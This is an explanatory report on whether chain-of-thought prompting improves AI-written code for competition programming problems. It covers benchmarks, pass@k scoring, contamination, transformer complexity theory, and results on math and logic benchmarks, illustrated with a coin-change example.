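# Chain-of-Thought Prompting and the Correctness of AI-Written Code on Hard Algorithmic Problems

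## Step-by-step prompting and how code for hard problems is graded

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a large language model to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Researchers first showed its value on arithmetic word problems and logic puzzles, and have since tried it on code, where a correct answer is a program that passes every test. Programming contests supply some of the hardest coding problems, because the problem statement describes a task and the contestant must find the algorithm.

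A language model produces text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the tokens so far, picks one and appends it. The probability of a whole text of L tokens is therefore a product:

p(c₁ … c_L) = p(c₁) × p(c₂ | c₁) × … × p(c_L | c₁ … c_{L−1})

The prompt is the text the user supplies, and it comes first in this sequence. Everything in the prompt, and everything written since, influences what the model writes next. The model cannot delete a token, but it can write a correction later.

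### Direct and step-by-step prompts

A direct prompt asks only for the code. A step-by-step prompt asks the model to write intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. Step-by-step prompts come in two basic forms.

The older form of step-by-step prompting uses worked examples. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) placed a few solved questions before the new one, with the working written out. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. An ordinary worked example gives only the answer, 11. The chain-of-thought version first shows that 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The new question is how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. After the ordinary example, the model answered 27. After the chain-of-thought example, it wrote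 that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, the correct answer. The same model gave both answers, without retraining.

The second form is a bare instruction. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) used no examples and began the model's answer with the words "Let's think step by step". They called the model twice for each question, first to get the reasoning and then, with that reasoning added to the prompt, to extract a final answer in the right format. The instruction can be used unchanged on any task, whereas worked examples take effort to write and lose their effect when they do not resemble the question. Good examples still gave better results in their experiments. A common variant for code is the planning prompt, in which the user asks for a plan or outline of the program before the code.

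### Reasoning that a model was trained to do

Since about 2024, developers have also sold and released reasoning models, which write long chains of thought without being asked. *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes how prompting led to these models. After the early prompting work, researchers trained models on examples of written-out reasoning, but the supply of good examples limited the gains. They then turned to reinforcement learning, a training method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The reward depends on the outcome, and *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) explains that it comes from fields such as mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer. For code, that check can be running the program on tests, which is also how contestants are graded.

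*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its R1 model in several stages. The company began with a few thousand examples of conversational reasoning, applied reinforcement learning, trained on a filtered mixture of reasoning and ordinary data, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning. Because R1 learned to reason during training, it normally does so even when given a direct prompt. The text a reasoning model writes before its answer is called its reasoning trace.

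Adding "think step by step" to a question can make an ordinary model reason in steps when it otherwise might not. A reasoning model already does this, and in its developer guide *Reasoning best practices*, OpenAI calls the instruction unnecessary and warns that it can sometimes hinder performance. Readers can therefore learn little about the value of trained reasoning from a prompt comparison on an ordinary model, or about the value of a prompt from a reasoning model's contest score.

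According to OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models*, a model trained to reason may write anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens on one problem. Developers can raise or lower this amount with an effort setting. They can also set an output budget, which caps the total tokens for reasoning and answer combined. If reasoning uses up the whole budget, the user pays for the tokens but receives no code, a failure this report calls overflow. OpenAI suggests that newcomers reserve at least 25,000 tokens.

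### One small problem, worked several ways

A simple exercise shows how a chain of thought can help and harm. The program must find the fewest coins that make a given amount, for any set of coin values and any amount. For example, it might have to make 6 from coins worth 1, 3 and 4. Current models solve this textbook exercise under any prompt, but the ways of getting it right and wrong are typical of harder problems.

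Suppose that a direct prompt leads the model to the most familiar code for making change. That code is greedy, which means that it always takes the largest coin that still fits:

```python
def greedy(coins, amount):
    count = 0
    for coin in sorted(coins, reverse=True):
        count += amount // coin
        amount %= coin
    return count
```

To make 6 from coins of 1, 3 and 4, greedy code takes a 4 and two 1s, which is three coins, but the right answer is two 3s. Greedy code is correct for the coins of most real currencies, which is one reason models have so much of it to imitate.

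Now suppose that a step-by-step prompt leads the model to write some reasoning first. It proposes the greedy rule, tries it on 6, gets 4 + 1 + 1, looks for something shorter and finds 3 + 3. With that counterexample on the page, the model drops the rule and turns to dynamic programming, a technique that solves every smaller version of a problem once and stores the results. The fewest coins for the amounts 0 to 5 are 0, 1, 2, 1, 1 and 2. The last coin in any solution for 6 must be a 1, a 3 or a 4, which leaves 5, 3 or 2 still to make, and those need 2, 1 and 2 coins. The best choice is the 3, for a total of 1 + 1 = 2. In code:

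```python
def fewest(coins, amount):
    best = [0] + [float("inf")] * amount
    for a in range(1, amount + 1):
        for coin in coins:
            if coin <= a:
                best[a] = min(best[a], best[a - coin] + 1)
    return best[amount]
```

The same prompt can also produce a bad chain of thought. The model might write that the largest coin leaves the smallest remainder, that a smaller remainder never needs more coins than a larger one, and that the greedy rule is therefore optimal. It then writes greedy code below this proof. The second step is false, since a remainder of 2 needs two coins and a remainder of 3 needs only one. Testing the amount 6 would have exposed the mistake, but the model didn't test it, and every later token now depends on text that includes the false proof. Wei and colleagues similarly found that small models wrote "fluent but illogical" chains of thought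 and were less accurate than with ordinary prompting.

A third chain might find a correct method that is far too slow, such as trying every possible sequence of coins and keeping the shortest. Nine sequences make 6, but more than 10²⁰ make 100, for which the dynamic programming code needs only about 300 steps. Zheng, Decugis and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?* When step-by-step prompts made results worse on contest problems, the poor plans were usually brute-force approaches that exceeded the time limit.

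### What makes a competition problem hard

Competition problems come from programming contests, where a server grades each submission by running it on hidden tests under time and memory limits. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, divide solving one into reading the problem statement, finding an algorithm and implementing it. The statement may run to several paragraphs, much of it a story irrelevant to the solution. The model must then find an algorithm itself, whereas most earlier tests of AI-written code told it more or less what to implement.

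The time limit narrows the choice of algorithm. One problem that Li, Choi and colleagues reproduce allows two seconds and 256 megabytes of memory for strings of up to 100,000 characters, so a method that compares every character with every other would be too slow. Contest authors choose input sizes with the time limit in mind, and the obvious method often fails only because it is too slow.

Submissions can also fail on edge cases, which are unusual inputs that the statement permits but a hasty programmer forgets. For example, coins of 3 and 4 can't add up to 5. The dynamic programming code above returns infinity for that amount, so it fails if the problem asks for −1 when no solution exists, even though its algorithm is right. Contestants see a few example tests in the statement but none of the hidden ones. If those examples use coins of 1, 5 and 10, even the greedy program passes them.

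Much of the research uses problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site that runs each submission and returns a verdict. "Accepted" means the program passed every test, "wrong answer" means it printed something incorrect, "time limit exceeded" means it ran too long, and "compile error" means the code could not be turned into a runnable program. Other verdicts cover crashes and using too much memory.

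Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators*, collected the verdicts on programs written by GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. On average, 70% of the failures were wrong answers on the first test, which usually is or includes the example in the problem statement. Compile errors and exceeded time limits each made up about 3%. GPT-4 could therefore write valid code, and it most often failed because the code did not do what the problem asked. The figure for time limits may understate how many programs were too slow, because judging stops at the first failed test, and a program that is wrong on test 1 never runs on the large inputs that would show it is also slow.

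Codeforces also gives each problem one of 28 difficulty ratings, from 800 to 3500. The site rates both problems and users with a version of the Elo system from chess, and bases a problem's rating on how contestants of known strength performed during the contest. Li, Choi and colleagues estimated a rating of 1238 for AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that writes contest programs without writing out any reasoning. That put it ahead of 72% of the users who had entered a contest in the previous six months.

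### Counting successes

Language models choose tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can yield a correct program on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes every test. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the usual way to estimate it. For each problem the researcher generates n programs, where n is at least k, and counts the number c that are correct. Then

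pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k programs that contain no correct one. The score for a whole benchmark is the average over its problems.

If c = 2 of n = 10 programs are correct, the formula for k = 1 gives 1 − 8/10, or 20%, the plain pass rate. For k = 3, there are 120 ways to choose three of the ten programs, and 56 of them contain only wrong ones, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53.3%. The shortcut of computing 1 − 0.8³ from the 20% pass rate gives 48.8%. Chen and colleagues showed that this shortcut is biased and too low on average. They generated 200 programs per problem to keep the estimate steady. The formula remains in use, for instance in *CodeForge-MA* (2026), a study of multilingual code generation.

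The meaning of a pass@k score depends on k. Codex, the model Chen and colleagues tested, solved 28.8% of their problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100. The second figure applies in practice only if someone has the hidden tests and can use them to pick out a program that passes. For a person who asks for code once, pass@1 is the relevant score. A prompt that makes a model's attempts more varied can raise pass@100 while leaving pass@1 unchanged or lowering it.

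Contests fall between the two, since contestants may submit more than once but are penalized for each failure. Li, Choi and colleagues imitated this with a measure they wrote as n@k, which others call pass n@k. The model generates k programs, and the researchers choose n of them using only information a contestant would have, usually the example tests in the problem statement. The problem counts as solved if at least one of the n passes the hidden tests. In the case above, suppose that four of the ten programs pass the examples, including the two correct ones. If the researchers submit one of the four at random, pass 1@10 is 50%, compared with a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@10 of 100%. AlphaCode relied heavily on this selection, generating up to a million programs per problem and using the examples to eliminate about 99% of them.

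Another reason Zheng and colleagues prefer pass n@k is that it counts every generated program in k. Some methods let a model see its failed tests and try again, and pass@k treats a dialogue of three attempts as one. Counting every program allows these methods to be compared fairly with plain repetition.

### The benchmarks

Five collections of problems recur in the research on prompts for code.

HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues released in 2021, has 164 short Python tasks with an average of 7.7 tests each. They compare some of the tasks to simple interview questions. MBPP, from the same year, has similarly basic tasks, some with descriptions so ambiguous that its creators issued a cleaned-up subset.

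CodeContests, released with AlphaCode in 2022, has about 13,000 training problems and 165 test problems. The test problems all come from Codeforces and are newer than anything in the training data. TACO (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2023) draws on CodeContests and several contest sites. It has 1,000 test problems, 200 at each of five difficulty levels, which makes it useful for testing whether a prompt helps more on harder problems. In a single attempt, GPT-4 solved 31.5% of the easy problems and 2% of the very hard ones.

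*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and labels each with its release date. By May 2024 it held 511 problems, only nine of them from Codeforces.

"Hard" means different things in different papers. In LiveCodeBench, a hard Codeforces problem is rated above 1000 and no higher than 1300, because the compilers left out problems that nearly every model of the time failed. Huang and colleagues call problems "difficult" if they are rated from 1700 to 2400 and easy if they are rated 1100 or lower, so a problem rated 1100 is hard in one paper and easy in the other. Neither range includes the highest-rated problems, and Huang and colleagues count only about 57% of the problems on the site as rated below 2400. Claims about whether step-by-step prompts help on hard problems therefore can't be interpreted well without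 the ratings.

The quality of the tests varies as well. For each of several collections, Li, Choi and colleagues took 50 problems on which a small version of their model had passed the tests, and read one passing solution to each. In HumanEval, 30% of these solutions were wrong. In an early form of CodeContests the figure was 62%, and adding tests and removing poorly tested problems reduced it to 4%. Even then, 46% of the accepted solutions were either wrong or too slow for the original limits. CodeContests therefore accepts some slow, brute-force programs that Codeforces would reject, and these are one of the main things a good chain of thought ought to prevent.

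### Contamination

Language models learn from large amounts of internet text, which includes old contest problems and their solutions. Contamination is the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data. A contaminated model may score well by recalling an answer it could not have worked out. Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval by hand for this reason, after finding more than ten public code repositories with solutions to Codeforces problems.

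Huang and colleagues measured how large the effect could be. They gave GPT-4 nearly 5,000 Codeforces problems and sorted the results by release date. OpenAI had announced that the model's training data ended in September 2021. The shares of problems solved, with GPT-4 giving its single most probable answer to each, were:

| Codeforces rating | Released October 2010 to September 2021 | Released October 2021 to November 2023 |
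|---|---|---|
| 800–1100 | 81.42% | 11.73% |
| 1200–1600 | 43.72% | 0.00% |
| 1700–2400 | 11.41% | 0.00% |

The gap remained when GPT-4 had more attempts. With five tries at each of the easiest problems, it solved 94% of the old ones at least once and 20% of the new ones. The prompt for these figures also asked for an explanation of the algorithm, so it was not purely direct. A fuller step-by-step prompt recovered only a little of the loss on easy problems and none on difficult ones.

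Newer problems may be harder than old ones with the same rating, but two further results suggest that this isn't the main explanation. GPT-4-turbo, a later version with training data up to April 2023, beat the original GPT-4 on easy problems from the period between their cutoffs, then did much worse on problems from after its own. On easy problems from January 2020 to September 2021, GPT-4 solved 73% and DeepSeek-Coder, an open model for programming, solved 23%, but on problems from the following two years both solved about 12%. If GPT-4's lead came from better reasoning, it should have persisted on the newer problems. Jain and colleagues found the same kind of fall on LeetCode problems for three other models, at a different date for each.

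Contamination inflates scores and can also distort comparisons between prompts. If a model has effectively memorised a solution, a direct prompt may be enough to retrieve it, leaving little for written reasoning to improve. The same step-by-step prompt could then look useless on old problems and helpful on new ones, or the reverse if the new ones are too hard for the model. Benchmarks that date their problems let researchers test each model only on problems newer than its training data, but this protection is temporary. The 511 problems that LiveCodeBench held by May 2024 were new to the models of that time, but a model trained in 2026 may well have seen all of them.

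## Theory: what written steps can add to a model's computation

A model that has never seen a problem's solution has to work one out, and its architecture limits how much it can work out between one token and the next. Nearly all language models are transformers, which are neural networks made of stacked layers. In each layer, every position in the text gathers information from earlier positions, an operation called attention, and then applies a small calculation to the result. All positions do this at the same time, using only the results of the layer below. A longer prompt therefore lets the model do more work in parallel but does not add layers. A model with 60 layers gets 60 rounds of computation, each building on the last, before it has to pick the next token, however hard the question is.

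Writing out steps lets a model do more sequential computation than a single pass through its layers allows, because each new pass can read the intermediate results already written and build on them. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, describe this as an increase in "effective depth", which grows in proportion to the length of the chain.

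The coin exercise shows the difference. Let f(a) be the fewest coins of 1, 3 and 4 that make the amount a:

| a | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(a) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Each cell in the table depends on the cells 1, 3 and 4 places before it, so f(6) needs f(5), which needs f(4), and so on down to f(0). A model that follows this rule and answers without writing out steps must compute this whole chain within its layers. That is feasible for f(6), but the chain for f(600) is 600 steps long. A model that writes out the table does the same small amount of work for cell 600 as for cell 6.

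These coins also have a shortcut. For every amount except 2, f(a) is a/4 rounded up, so a model that knows this can answer 150 for the amount 600 without any table. A problem may therefore not need written steps even if its obvious method is long. To prove that a problem does need them, theorists have to rule out every possible shortcut, and for this they turn to complexity theory.

### What transformers can solve with and without written steps

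Complexity theorists model parallel computation with circuits, which are networks of logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from input to output, which determines how long it takes to run if all gates work in parallel. TC⁰ is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of fixed depth, with a number of gates polynomial in the input length, where some gates can take a majority vote over any number of inputs. NC¹ allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length, but limits each gate to two inputs. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Most theorists believe that some problems in NC¹ are not in TC⁰, but nobody has proved it.

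Feng and colleagues studied two tasks, evaluating an arithmetic expression with brackets and solving a system of linear equations, both modulo a prime so that only finitely many numbers occur. They proved that if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width can solve either task at every input length without writing intermediate steps. The proof assumes that the transformer stores numbers with about log n bits of precision for an input of length n. The result follows because such a transformer is no more powerful than a TC⁰ circuit, while both tasks are at least as hard as any problem in NC¹.

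"Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought: A Theoretical Perspective" constructs transformers that solve arithmetic problems and systems of equations by writing out the working. Five layers are enough to simplify an arithmetic expression one operation at a time, and four are enough to eliminate one variable after another from the equations. The networks stay the same size however long the problem is.

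Another theorem in the same paper covers dynamic programming, the technique behind the coin table. A transformer of constant size can fill in the table and give the right answer if the number of cells is polynomial in the input length, each cell depends on a fixed number of input tokens and earlier cells, and a small network can compute the formula for a cell. The positions of those earlier cells may depend on the cell's own position but not on the input values. The coin table meets these conditions when the coins are fixed in advance. If the input lists the coins, the positions of the earlier cells depend on the input values, and the theorem does not directly apply.

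The length of the chain matters too. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's power grows with the number of tokens it may write before answering:

| Written steps for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | At most the problems solvable with logarithmic memory |
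| Proportional to n | Every task that a finite-state machine can do, and some others |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time, the class P |

To get the last two rows, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard abstract computer, by writing one token for each of the machine's steps and looking back to find what the machine last stored at a given place. The construction uses idealised attention and a slightly modified architecture. They found no concrete problem on which a logarithmic number of steps would help, so a very short chain adds little in their theory. They also warn that a polynomial number of passes through a large model is probably impractical.

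Three years later, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) still reports that essentially all known results place transformers without written steps inside TC⁰, and that transformers with unlimited steps can simulate any Turing machine.

The gap between the first row and the third depends on TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (June 2026) described strong lower bounds against TC⁰ as still "a central open problem". AI systems have since settled some old questions in complexity theory, including VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. But Lance Fortnow (2026) wrote on the blog *Computational Complexity* that the VP ≠ VNP proof gives no technique for separating traditional complexity classes, and TC⁰ and NC¹ are both traditional classes.

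*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) avoids relying on the conjecture by making a stricter assumption, that each number inside the transformer has a fixed number of bits, as the 16-bit and 32-bit numbers in real models do. If it answers immediately, such a transformer can solve only problems in AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without the majority votes. AC⁰ is proven to exclude some simple tasks, such as working out the combined effect of a long list of rearrangements of five objects. With T written steps, the transformer can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can, and its internal representation needs to grow only with the logarithm of the input length. The number of steps needed for the rearrangement task grows only linearly with the length of the list.

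Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on tasks that theorists believe are inherently serial, including the rearrangements and repeated squaring. The models needed great depth or failed altogether unless they wrote out steps, in which case they succeeded once their depth passed a small threshold.

### From what a model could compute to what it learns

These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Feng and colleagues tested this by training small transformers on a million examples of each of four tasks (arithmetic, equations and two classic dynamic programming problems). Three-layer models got nearly everything right when their training examples included the intermediate steps, while models trained on the answers alone mostly stayed below 60%, even with five layers. After training on arithmetic expressions with up to 15 operators, the step-by-step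 model still did well on expressions with 16 to 18. However, all of its training examples spelled out the algorithm, so the experiment tested whether a model can carry out a method, not whether it can discover one.

Written steps can help even where the theorems don't require them. Parity, or whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of 1s, is in TC⁰, yet transformers struggle to learn it on long inputs. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) relates this difficulty to the fact that flipping any one bit flips the answer. Training rarely finds functions this sensitive to every part of the input unless the model can write the running parity after each bit, so that it only has to take one small step at a time.

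Kang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Empirical Complexity of Reasoning and Planning in LLMs*, attribute the advantage of written steps to how much less a model has to learn. For a task that takes six whole numbers between −100 and 100, a model that memorised every answer would need about 66 trillion entries, while a step that combines three such numbers needs about 8 million. They tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with a dynamic programming task that involves choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without taking two neighbours. Worked examples that included every value needed for the next step often beat terser ones by more than 20 points. The terser examples, which left the model to look up those values itself, did about as well as asking for the answer directly. A chain of thought can thus have the right form and still help little if it omits the values the next step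 needs.

### How long the chain has to be

Amiri and colleagues also proved that some problems require long chains in a simplified transformer where each attention head reads exactly one earlier position. Such a model needs a chain at least proportional to the length of the input to compute parity, multiply two numbers, find a median or decide whether one point in a network can be reached from another. The proofs do not rely on any unproved conjecture.

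A model cannot compute parity correctly on every input if its chain grows more slowly than the input. In that case, we can fix some of the input bits so that all the attention heads read only fixed bits. This determines every token of the chain and the final answer while many other bits are still free. Changing a free bit changes the parity but not the answer, so the model must be wrong on one of the two inputs. Other problems need no chain. For example, one head that detects a 0 is enough to check whether all bits are 1.

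In experiments on strings of up to 500 bits, transformers learned to compute parity if the chain of thought included at least about every third running result. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini, wrote chains whose length grew at least linearly with the input length.

*Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) reviews bounds of this kind and notes that few exist. For reachability in a network without loops, it reports a bound of |E| log |V| from the same line of work, where |E| is the number of connections and |V| the number of points. With 100,000 of each, a common size in programming contests, this is about 1.7 million steps, up to an unspecified constant factor.

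Limits on what a model can do *without* a chain are much less informative at realistic sizes. Chen, Peng and Wu proved in 2024 that a transformer must fail on a certain task of depth L in a single pass whenever H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)), where H is the number of attention heads, d their dimension, p the precision in bits and n the input length. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) points out that this bound applies only to astronomically long inputs. For a modest model with 32 heads, dimension 128 and 16-bit numbers, H × d × p is 65,536, so even at L = 1 the input would need 65,536¹⁶ tokens, or about 10⁷⁷. The theorem of Feng and colleagues is also asymptotic. It guarantees that any given transformer fails at some input length, but does not establish whether that length is a hundred tokens or far longer than any practical input.

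### From computing answers to writing programs

In all of these results the model itself produces the answer, but in a programming contest it writes a program, and the computer that runs the program does the serial work. The seven-line dynamic programming function for the coin exercise can fill the table for 6 or for 600. So even a proof that no model could state f(600) without written steps would not show that a model needs written steps to write this function.

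A direct prompt for code also differs from the no-steps case in the theorems, where the model gives its whole answer at once. A 200-token program takes 200 passes through the layers, and each pass can use the code written so far. But the direct prompt removes the model's opportunity to work something out before committing to an approach. The third line of the greedy function sorts the coins from largest to smallest, which commits the program to the greedy approach, and nothing before that line tests whether the greedy rule is correct.

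The theorems apply most directly to checking a program by hand. When a model tests the greedy rule on the amount 6, each step depends on the one before, as in the serial tasks Li and colleagues studied. The chain can be short because the examples in a problem statement usually have small inputs. Such checks could matter a great deal, since most of the GPT-4 failures Huang and colleagues recorded came on the first test, which is usually one of those examples.

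On a large test, a model can't trace a graph program with 100,000 connections if the trace takes over a million steps, but it can estimate the running time. For example, a one-line calculation shows that comparing each of 100,000 items with every other takes about 10 billion steps, which is enough to rule the method out.

Finding the algorithm probably also benefits from serial work, because a contestant has to propose an idea, look for a counterexample and then revise it. But theorems about inputs that grow without limit are of little use here, since a problem statement is at most a few pages long. None of the results above gives a minimum number of steps for discovering an algorithm.

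Finding an algorithm may be less like filling in a table than like playing the Game of 24, which Kang and colleagues also studied. The player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24, and a solution is easy to check but hard to find. GPT-4 did badly with a short chain of thought and much better when a search procedure let it explore several branches and abandon the poor ones. If finding an algorithm is similar, a short plan that follows the first idea may add little, and a long reasoning trace that tries several ideas may add more. Feng and colleagues also acknowledge that they do not explain how a prompt gets a model to produce useful steps, which is what a user who types "think step by step" is relying on.

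### Does a chain of thought add information?

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation*, offer a different explanation, designed for code. Let X be the problem statement, C the chain of thought and Y the correct code, and let H be Shannon entropy, which measures average uncertainty in bits. They measure the value of the chain as

I(Y;C|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,C)

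This is the uncertainty about the code for a reader who has only the statement, minus the uncertainty that remains after that reader has also seen the chain. With an optimal decoder, they argue, this quantity equals the improvement in the expected log-likelihood of the correct code. They also give an upper limit:

I(Y;C|X) ≤ L log₂ V

where L is the number of tokens in the chain and V the size of the vocabulary. Longer chains can therefore hold more information, though Jin and colleagues add that they risk more noise. Irrelevant or invented reasoning, they write, may "even increase uncertainty".

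That last claim can't be true of the measure as defined. Extra evidence never raises entropy on average, so H(Y|X,C) is at most H(Y|X), even though a single misleading chain can leave a reader less certain.

A more serious problem is that I(Y;C|X) is zero for excellent and terrible plans alike when the model writes the chain from the problem statement. The random choices it makes along the way are unrelated to which code is correct, so a reader with X and unlimited computing power could generate such chains at will and would learn nothing about Y from reading one. The two entropies are therefore equal. The same is true if a stronger model writes the plan from the same statement, as in some of the experiments by Jin and colleagues. I(Y;C|X) can be positive only if the chain draws on something else, such as a hint from a person who has seen the reference solution. Since plans do sometimes improve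 code, the gain must come from computation. Assuming an optimal decoder rules out this gain, because such a decoder would not need the plan.

The length limit is correct but too loose to be useful. With a vocabulary of 100,000, each token can hold at most 16.6 bits, so a 300-token program holds at most about 5,000 bits, and a 300-token chain can hold just as many. The limit therefore gives no reason to prefer free-form reasoning, which Jin and colleagues put at 2,000 to 7,000 tokens, over a structured plan of 200 to 700. In their experiments, they measured pass@1 and token counts as stand-ins for I(Y;C|X), so the results do not depend on the theory.

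The idea can be repaired by defining information in a way that accounts for the reader's limits. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) replaces the ideal reader with a chosen family of predictors, such as all neural networks of a certain size. It defines uncertainty as the lowest average prediction error, in bits, that any member of the family can achieve. For example, an encrypted letter contains the whole message in Shannon's sense for anyone who can in principle break the code, but it has no usable information for a reader who can't. Decrypting the letter creates usable information but adds none in Shannon's sense.

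A chain of thought can do the same for a transformer. The statement of the coin problem already implies that the greedy rule fails, but a model may not be able to work this out in one pass. Once it has written that 3 + 3 uses fewer coins than 4 + 1 + 1, the next token can depend on that fact. The best predictor in a family can always ignore a useless chain, so usable information doesn't fall below zero either. But a particular trained model is not the best predictor, and it may rely on a false proof and write worse code as a result.

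### When a plan pays off

A simple formula, which is this report's own and not taken from the literature, brings these gains and losses together. Let q be the chance that the model's plan is right, a the chance that it writes correct code after a right plan, b the same chance after a wrong plan, and o the chance of overflow. Then

P(correct) = (1 − o) × (q × a + (1 − q) × b)

The value of b is small but not zero because the model may depart from a bad plan or the tests may miss the error. The illustration below uses invented numbers, with a = 0.8, b = 0.02, and a direct prompt that succeeds 20% of the time.

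| Chance of a right plan, q | Chance of overflow, o | P(correct) | Difference from direct prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.254 | +0.054 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0.137 | −0.063 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.178 | −0.022 |

With no overflow, the plan has to be right about 23% of the time to match the direct prompt. When q is 0.30, the advantage disappears once overflow exceeds about 21%. The same prompt can therefore help on one set of problems and hurt on another. On harder problems, right plans are likely to be rarer and reasoning longer, so both terms may get worse.

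The formula treats overflow as unrelated to plan quality, which is probably too pessimistic. A model that can't find a good approach may keep reasoning until it runs out of tokens, and most of those attempts would have failed anyway. If every overflow in the third row happened on an attempt with a wrong plan, the success rate would be 0.248 instead of 0.178, almost as high as with no overflow.

A pass rate alone is not enough to tell these causes apart. A score of 0.178 could also come from a model that never reaches its output limit but has a correct plan only 20% of the time. Raising the limit would help only a model that reaches it, so researchers need to count attempts that end without any code separately from those that end with wrong code.

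## Results on mathematics, logic and general-knowledge benchmarks

The theorems do not predict how much a step-by-step prompt will raise a real model's score. People expected such prompts to help with code mostly because of experiments on word problems, puzzles and exam questions, whose answers are numbers, letters or short phrases.

### The first results

Wei and colleagues wrote eight worked examples by hand and used the same eight for four of their five sets of arithmetic word problems. The hardest set was GSM8K, a collection of grade-school problems that mostly take two to eight steps. They compared examples that showed only the answers with examples that showed the working, on models of very different sizes. Size here means the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. These are the percentages of GSM8K problems solved:

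| Model | Parameters | Examples with answers only | Examples with working |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion (presumed) | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion (presumed) | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| Codex | not given | 19.7 | 63.1 |

Chain-of-thought prompting made the small models slightly worse and roughly tripled the scores of the large ones. Codex, OpenAI's programming model, gained the most. The effect also depended on how many operations a problem needed. The largest GPT-3 model fell from 90.9% to 88.8% on word problems that need one operation, but rose from 33.8% to 91.7% on a set of problems that need several.

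Three variations on the prompt tested why the working helps. They used LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters that solved 6.5% of GSM8K with answers only and 14.3% with the working. In the first, the model wrote a row of dots before its answer, which gave it extra passes through its layers but no intermediate results to use, and it solved 6.4%. In the second, it wrote the reasoning after the answer and solved 6.1%. So the steps helped because of their content, and only when they came before the answer. In the third, the model wrote just an equation before the answer and solved 5.4%. In an example from Wei and colleagues, a player scores 4 points in the first half of a game and 25% more in the second, and the model must find the total. Prompted for just an equation, it wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 = 6. With a chain of thought, it worked out that the player scored 5 points in the second half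 and correctly answered 9.

Kojima and colleagues then showed that large models did not need the examples. Adding only "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the same GPT-3 model's score on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%, compared with 48.7% with eight worked examples. The wording mattered a great deal. The researchers tried 16 phrases on MultiArith, a set of multi-step word problems on which the direct prompt scored 17.7%. "Let's think step by step" scored 78.7%, "Let's think" scored 57.5%, and "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8%.

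Their results also show how a weak baseline can exaggerate the benefit of step-by-step prompting. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts, the direct prompt scored 12.7% and the step-by-step prompt 54.8%. When the researchers instead asked for the final answer with the plain phrase "The answer is", the direct prompt scored 54.3% and the step-by-step prompt 52.3%, so the 42-point gain disappeared. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, the step-by-step prompt did worse than the direct one with either phrasing.

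### Where the gains are

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched 4,642 papers from three conferences held that year and found 110 that compared a step-by-step prompt with a direct one on the same model and data. These papers contained 1,218 comparisons over 264 datasets. When a paper had tried several prompts of either kind, the researchers used the best one of that kind, which guards against the weak baselines just described.

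Writing out steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across all other categories, the average score was 56.8% with written steps and 56.1% without. Sprague and colleagues do not count this 0.7-point difference as a success for step-by-step prompting, because it uses more computation. A fairer comparison would give the direct prompt the same amount of computation, for example by combining the answers to several prompts.

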